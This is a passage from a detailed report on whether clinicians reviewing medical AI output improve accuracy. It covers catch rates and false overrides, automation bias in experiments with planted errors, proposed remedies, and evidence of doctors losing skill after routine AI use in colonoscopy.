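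### Better review as the answer

Defenders of review can reply that all this describes bad review, which hospitals could improve. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen agree with the critics that a clinician's involvement isn't meaningful oversight by itself. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene.

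In the thyroid clinic, the doctor would know how often the tool wrongly flags cysts and would have a few minutes to look at the nodule again. Declining a biopsy would take no more paperwork than ordering one, and the doctor could cancel any referral the software had already made. A hospital can arrange each of these. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, takes a similar view in Orenstein; he believes that studies in which AI alone outperformed experts using AI show that clinicians need training to use it well.

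Better review is also compatible with much of what the institutional critics want. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* asks developers to document a tool's limits and validate updates, hospitals to test and monitor it locally, and clinicians to interpret its output for each patient, so clinicians still review the output but are no longer the only safeguard.

This reply is weaker against Emanuel, because better conditions help only if they raise the catch rate without causing too many false overrides. Time is also much harder to provide than authority. A hospital can change its rules on overriding the AI fairly cheaply, but giving doctors two more minutes for every output means hiring more doctors or checking fewer outputs. A hospital that can't review everything properly has to choose what to review, which is already close to case allocation. Langlotz himself accepts that AI may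 work best without human oversight on some screening scans that are almost certainly normal.

### The questions in dispute

1. Does a clinician with AI decide better than the better of the two alone? Emanuel expects the answer to be no wherever AI is consistently ahead, while Langlotz thinks trained clinicians can still add something.
2. How many of the AI's mistakes do clinicians catch, and how many of its right answers do they spoil? Defenders of review need the catch rate to improve substantially when reviewers have enough time, knowledge and authority.
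3. Does checking the AI's work take less time than doing the work without it? If it doesn't, review has to justify itself by making care safer or better.
4. Are patients as safe when an AI takes over a whole task? Simulated cases can't settle this, and the answer may differ between taking a history, translating instructions and clearing a scan.
5. Who should answer for a mistake? This is partly a moral question, but it also has a practical side, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for overriding the AI may stop overriding it.

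## Whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone

A clinician who checks an AI's answers will correct some of the wrong ones and make some of the right ones wrong. Which happens more often depends partly on the clinician and partly on how accurate the AI is.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the clinician's catch rate and *o* the false override rate. After review, the correct answers are the ones the AI got right and the clinician left alone, plus the ones the AI got wrong and the clinician fixed:

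reviewed accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The AI alone scores *a*, so review beats it only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *a·o*. This rearranges the earlier condition on the ratio of the two rates.

Suppose a clinician reviewing an AI's answers corrects half of the wrong ones and changes one in 20 of the right ones to a wrong answer. If the AI is right 92% of the time, review lowers accuracy slightly, to 91.4% (0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.5). If the AI is right only 75% of the time, review raises accuracy to 83.75% (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5), a gain of almost nine percentage points.

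| AI alone | Mistakes fixed per 10,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 10,000 cases | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,250 | 375 | 83.75% |
| 92% | 400 | 460 | 91.4% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the clinician has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. With these two rates, review makes the results less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. Reviewed accuracy still rises as the AI improves, but by only 0.45 points for every point the AI gains, and it can never pass 95% because the clinician spoils one right answer in 20. In Google's g-AMIE study, physicians similarly lowered the diagnostic quality of the AI's notes by editing them.

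These rates are invented for the example, but researchers can measure real catch rates by planting errors in AI output. In practice, the rates probably change as the AI changes. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School gives an economic reason in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. When an AI is nearly always right, workers can reasonably expect to find nothing, so they inspect its output less carefully, and employers have to pay them more to stay careful. If a clinician never overrides the AI, both the catch rate and the false override rate are zero, and the hospital is paying for a review that neither harms nor improves accuracy.

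### What the formula leaves out

Weighting errors by harm can reverse the result. In the 92% example, patients are better off with the review if the errors the clinician fixes are on average more than 1.15 times as harmful as those the clinician introduces. A clinician who stops dangerous treatments and whose own errors are mostly needless follow-up tests could easily meet that threshold. A clinician who overrides correct cancer warnings would need a far better record than the formula suggests.

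The clinician's and the AI's errors can also be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur on the same cases. A doctor who is right 80% of the time might be right on only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, because those are often hard cases, such as a faint fracture or a common disease with unusual symptoms. The formula accounts for this if the hospital measures the catch rate on the AI's actual mistakes, but not if it guesses the rate from the doctor's general ability. A mediocre doctor who errs on different cases from the AI, perhaps because they have examined the patient, can be a better reviewer than an excellent one who errs on the same cases.

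Time matters too, since a gain of half a point might be worth ten seconds of a doctor's attention but not ten minutes.

### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that reported how well humans did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

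Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
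|---|---|---|
| Pair against humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (no complementarity). The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. One experiment in the collection kept the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of participants the same across several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the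 pair 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which in the formula means a higher catch rate and a lower false override rate. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the bird and hotel review results. If it is right, review will probably work less well when the AI is better at the task than its reviewers.

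The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular tool. Whether the participants were experts made no significant difference. About 85% of the results came from tasks with fixed options, which are more like reading a scan for a clot than drafting a note. Doctors now use AI mostly for writing, where a person and AI together did somewhat better than either alone, but that gain could be due to chance.

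The findings weakly support separating the roles of humans and AI. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance. The average effect in those three was g = +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could reflect anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Vaccaro nonetheless concluded in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that it is sometimes better to leave a task entirely to humans or entirely to AI.

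The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so very few can have used a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks. If the old pattern holds, people with AI now outperform people alone by a wider margin, but fall further behind the AI alone.

It may not hold, because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any of their experiments.

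When the AI explained its answers and participants got no feedback, participants working with the AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = +0.30), though the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. This makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns it was wrong. But no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, other differences between the studies could explain this result.

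Clinics are often bad places to learn this way. A doctor who overrides an AI's suggestion about a cough may never hear whether the cough went away, or hear only three months later, when the patient has also changed drugs and recovered from a cold. A hospital that wants its reviewers to improve would have to collect outcomes and send them to the reviewers.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

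Much of the case for role separation rests on an experiment by the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz, with Pranav Rajpurkar. They first released it in 2023, and the latest analysis is in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, or both. The study used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who had read the same cases, as the right answer.

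The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, which supports the argument that clinicians can use information the AI lacks. A statistical combination of each radiologist's own reading with the AI's estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the two together contained more information than the AI had alone, but the radiologists didn't manage to use it.

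To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. They modelled each radiologist's final judgement in odds (a 75% probability is odds of 3 to 1):

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds)

For the ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to what the radiologist already knows. The real radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (*b* was smaller than *d*), which is called automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

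Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI has detected only the same patch, and its finding, taken alone, would triple the odds. If the radiologist treats that finding as independent evidence, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. The correct probability is still 67%, because the radiologist's estimate already included the patch. Giving the AI half weight would raise the odds only to about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, so in this case underweighting the AI partly makes up for counting the patch twice.

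AI help can make a radiologist's decisions worse only if the radiologist double-counts information that the AI also used, which can move them too far and lead them to abandon a correct decision. A radiologist who only gives the AI's prediction too little weight still improves, but by less than they could. In the experiment, AI help improved the radiologists' readings when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

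Given those mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. So the experiment supports role separation given how radiologists use AI now, but it doesn't rule out Langlotz's hope that training could change that. Instructions alone don't seem to be enough, since the participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and data on its accuracy before they began.

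Changing how the AI is trained may also help. Moehring told Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly weaker AI can make for a better team if its developers train it on information the human doesn't already have. For example, a radiologist would count less of the same evidence twice with an AI that searched old records for earlier scans than with one that looked at the same X-ray.

The experiment is limited by its AI, which dates from 2019 and used only the image. The panel's opinion may also be wrong, although the results held under several other definitions of the right answer. But these radiologists don't seem unusual in underweighting AI advice, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in a separate experiment.

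Any advantage of pairing a clinician with AI may fade in daily practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In their first year with the AI, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right and wrongly overrode it less often, or they may have checked less carefully and caught fewer of its errors. Without an independent check of each diagnosis, nobody can tell how much each explanation accounts for the change. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the AI.

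Even after five years, some radiologists in this department rejected half of the AI's flags and others rejected almost none, so a single pair of rates for the whole department would describe few of its radiologists.

Other research on imaging has been more encouraging. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which AI help increased the share of disease that readers found by a relative 12%, which is augmentation. They also cite a 2022 study of breast cancer screening in which a combination of radiologists and AI did better than either alone, which shows that complementarity can happen in medicine.

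### Physicians with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of doctors and LLMs, run at the end of 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, all from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, all the physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely and propose next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers.

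Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores are for the whole written answer, so GPT-4 did not necessarily diagnose 92% of patients correctly.

The trial by Goh and colleagues shows that giving doctors access to a good model isn't enough to pass its ability on to them. It doesn't prove that doctors make AI perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. The doctors weren't reviewing the AI's answers. They had a chatbot and could ask it whatever they liked, and more than half of those in the GPT-4 group had used it less than once a month before the trial. When the model worked alone, it followed instructions that the researchers had refined. Its score also came from only three attempts at each of six cases, and its lead over the physicians without AI could plausibly have been anything from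 2 to 30 points.

Physicians benefited more from AI in later trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about treatment and further care instead of diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues tested a chatbot designed to collaborate with clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

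Changing how the doctor and the AI exchange opinions produced a clear gain. Clinicians using the AI still did not outperform the AI alone, which scored 90% in Everett's trial, though its lead over them was not statistically significant. The Kenyan trial also suggests that higher marks on written cases may not mean better results for patients.

### AI alone on simulated patients

Newer systems have a much larger lead over unaided doctors. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, for example, and another argues against the leading one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the work.

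The hardest cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

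*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, explains how the simulation works. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the rest of the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model judges the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

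Simulated cases are good for comparing diagnosticians because everyone faces the same patients and the answer is known. Unlike older exams, they also test the choice of what to ask and when to stop. Using AI as gatekeeper and judge seems to matter little. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found problems with eight, and none gave away the diagnosis. When physicians and the AI judge disagreed about a diagnosis, the judge had usually been too strict.

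However, the study simulated patients in text. The gatekeeper answered in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine, misunderstand the question or leave out something embarrassing. Nobody had to notice physical signs, such as how a patient walked. Every case from the journal also had a diagnosis worth publishing, so the study can't show how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they would normally call about cases like these. The study did not measure treatment or whether patients recovered.

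No physician in the comparison worked with MAI-DxO either, so the study gives the AI's accuracy for the formula but not how often a reviewer would correct its mistakes or overturn its right answers. It still suggests how careful a reviewer would have to be. Suppose physicians corrected 36% of MAI-DxO's mistakes on the hard cases, the same as their success rate on the whole set. That is probably too high, since the cases the AI got wrong are likely to be harder than average. At that rate, review would raise accuracy only if physicians changed fewer than about 7% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even though they would not have reached most of those right answers themselves. If they corrected 47% of its mistakes on the emergency cases, the limit would be about 12%. A physician could stay under either limit by overriding the AI only with a strong reason, such as a bedside finding the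 AI didn't have.

AI alone has also done well on actual patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, in which researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and tested it at three points between each patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. Across this and the study's other experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The patients had already been treated, so the model worked from what the staff had chosen to write down.

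Microsoft also plans to have patients at the same hospital talk to MAI-DxO themselves. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the AI's assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. To decide whether its doctors should review the AI's answers, a hospital would also need results from a group of doctors who had seen them.

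## Whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes

Ordinary clinics don't record the errors that reviewers miss, so most evidence on how often reviewers catch errors comes from experiments with planted ones.

### Four bad drafts in a doctor's inbox

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one got the name of a medicine wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

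The fourth was a draft reply about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The child needed emergency treatment, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the mistake.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one doctor in five must have edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use how often its doctors edit drafts to judge how carefully they check them.

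All but one of the doctors sent a patient something wrong, yet afterwards 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Every doctor in the experiment had a draft to work from, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Catching one-third of an AI's errors can still be useful. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that catch rate reduces the total number of errors as long as doctors introduce mistakes into fewer than about 1.8% of its right answers. A doctor who mostly adjusts the wording of messages could probably manage that. But a one-third catch rate is far from the "final filter" that the professional bodies have in mind.

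### Wrong diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult their usual references and a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the model's own recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

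Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with the faulty ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

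However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point gap came from doctors abandoning a diagnosis they would have reached themselves. Part of the gap may have arisen because doctors who got a wrong recommendation missed out on a correct one, which would have helped some of them.

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease as possible causes. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, but the biased models lowered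 it by about 11, leading clinicians into errors they would not have made alone.

That experiment used old models, but its result isn't unusual. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Errors on scans

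Radiologists might be better able to resist an AI's mistakes, since they can see the scan themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

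| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Their errors may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

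An AI can also mislead a reader by leaving something out. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was clear. The study had too few readers and too many AI errors in its test set to give a precise figure, but a 32-point drop from the readers' unaided performance is harder to dismiss than a comparison with good advice.

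Omissions are worse outside screening, because clinicians may have nothing to review. Sánchez reports that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays, and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse can examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but reviewing every alert could not have helped the patients the model missed, because it raised no alert for them.

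### Why mistakes get past the reviewer

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the cough opens a draft that reads "bronchitis". The doctor then starts from that diagnosis and looks for reasons to keep or reject it. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer anchoring. A six-week cough, perhaps with some phlegm, fits bronchitis, so the draft looks reasonable and the doctor never checks the medicine list. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors in their inbox experiment may similarly have failed to think of another diagnosis once the AI's seemed plausible.

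A doctor who had worked out the likely cause before opening the draft would at least notice a disagreement, but one who hasn't must redo most of the diagnostic work to check it properly. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI helps more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. When software marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist can look at the spot, but verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The hypothesis fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. It explains the mammogram experiment less well, because those radiologists could see the whole image and still followed wrong suggestions. A judgment of how suspicious a breast looks may be harder to verify than it sounds.

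Most of the AI's output is also fine. Fourteen of Biro's 18 drafts had no significant error, and the researchers think this may have made the doctors less watchful, like Bainbridge's operators. Fluent writing could add to the problem, though Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Time pressure can't be the only reason doctors miss the AI's mistakes, though they might name it first. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes for each case, much longer than doctors have for an inbox message, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, lists both time pressure and inexperience as risk factors.

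The transplant society also mentions that a clinician may follow the AI's recommendation because it is easier to defend than their own judgement, even when their own judgement is better. Such a clinician may have noticed the mistake and gone along with it anyway, like the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule. An experiment with invented patients and no risk of a lawsuit can't measure how often that happens.

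### How well planted errors predict real ones

In these experiments, between 22% and 50% of the AI outputs were wrong. Tools in clinical use usually make serious mistakes much less often, so Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice.

The high error rate in the Pakistani trial exaggerates the average harm. The adjusted loss was 14 points when half the recommendations were wrong, or about 28 points per faulty case. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong and doctors responded to it in the same way, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, which the benefit from the other 19 could easily outweigh.

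The catch rate is probably biased in the other direction, making it higher in experiments than in practice. A doctor who spots one absurd recommendation will read the next more suspiciously, and in an experiment with three errors in six cases, doctors have a good chance of spotting one early. In practice, a doctor may have signed 300 good drafts in a row and had no such warning. People also tend to be more careful when they know researchers will look at their work.

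Clinicians also have advantages in practice that they lack in an experiment. They can examine the patient, ask another question or call a colleague, and they have more reason to be careful because a mistake could hurt someone. The nurse in Nevada spotted the patient's dialysis catheter, but a written case would mention such a detail only if the researchers had thought to include it.

The balance between these effects likely depends on the task. For inbox messages, where a doctor often has little information beyond the message and the record, the real catch rate may well be lower than Biro's one-third. For a diagnosis made after an examination, it could be higher than in any of these experiments. Researchers also tend to plant mistakes that experts can agree are wrong, whereas a real mistake may be a missing question or a slightly misleading emphasis, which is harder to spot and score.

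Evidence from real consultations is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a report from a chatbot that had already talked to the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had received the report, and it did little better than chance. They also compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment in the two groups' notes and found no significant differences. Wholesale copying of the AI's assessments should have left some trace in the notes, so these results are some reassurance that doctors weren't doing that. They don't show how often doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, because the doctors may have checked the report carefully, agreed with it, or barely read it.

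### Training and explanations

Training is the obvious remedy for automation bias, but the Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of it don't make doctors immune. The trial doesn't show whether training helps because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. An untrained group might have lost 14 points or 25.

There are other reasons to doubt that training will help. Sánchez notes that attempts to reduce biases in doctors' own reasoning have had inconsistent benefits, partly because gaps in knowledge cause about as many diagnostic failures as bias does. For example, teaching doctors to trust AI less won't help one who doesn't know that lisinopril can cause a cough.

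Explanations have not clearly helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes either. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI's prediction. For the biased models, the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. Yet these clinicians' accuracy was still about 9 points lower than when they worked alone. Without explanations the loss was 11 points, and the difference could have been chance.

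One reason is that these explanations are less informative than they look. A separate calculation produces them after the AI has made its prediction, so they only approximate what the model did. Sánchez notes that two methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. Explanations seem more promising when a clinician can check them against something outside the model, such as a link to the line in the record where a medicine appears. Sánchez cites a review of safeguards in which identified sources, displayed uncertainty and clear routes for escalating a case did better than written justifications from the model.

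### Warning lights from other models

Qazi and colleagues then tested a more concrete remedy. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set expectations. The second was a case-specific accuracy rating, shown as a number with a traffic-light colour and calculated by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different families.

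Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or large enough to offset most of the damage seen in the earlier trial. Because the score covers all six cases, some of the gain may come from physicians trusting good advice more readily. That would also be useful, since clinicians in Kenya had ignored correct alerts.

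The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely, because a general accuracy figure is the same for right and wrong recommendations. If so, the trial in effect tested having other models check the first one.

Deliberate errors give such a check an easy test. The researchers inserted these mistakes, so there is no particular reason why three other models should share them. But those models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. The light would then be green on a wrong answer, and physicians might become less careful than they would have been with no light, as the breast-screening readers were when the AI left a cancer unmarked. A better trial would use errors that ChatGPT had made by itself.

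If the other models are good at spotting errors, a hospital could also have the software revise a faulty recommendation before the doctor sees it, or send the doctor only the cases on which the models disagree.

### Deciding before looking

Another remedy, which addresses anchoring, is for clinicians to commit to a view before looking at the AI's. Sánchez recommends a similar approach, in which doctors form hypotheses first, treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement.

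The evidence that clinicians catch more of the AI's mistakes when they give their own opinion first is weaker than one might expect. In the earlier trial of a collaborative chatbot, clinicians who did so scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so seeing its answer early would help on most cases. The average score could therefore hide a worse catch rate, among clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, on the few cases where it was wrong. A trial that planted errors and varied whether the clinician or the AI went first would settle this.

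Some new tools make it harder for clinicians to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which an AI listened to the consultation and made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. The researchers reported a signal of over-reliance in this study too.

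Forming a full opinion first also takes time, which defeats much of the purpose of a draft. A clinic could instead ask doctors for a quicker judgment, for example by having them read a parent's message and choose between "urgent" and "can wait" before opening the AI's reply. That takes a few seconds, and a doctor who had chosen "urgent" for the child with ketoacidosis would find it odd to send a note about stomach viruses. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it targets the most dangerous kind of error.

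### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

All these remedies depend on clinicians being able to recognise the mistake when they are paying attention. Clinicians may become less able to do this over time. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

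In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did all the examinations. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

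Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways nobody recorded. It didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection rates were low to begin with, compared with a US target of 35%.

The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Instead the rate fell, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

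Another figure makes it less clear that the doctors lost skill. With the AI switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced, even though AI raises detection in most trials. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain both low figures without any loss of skill.

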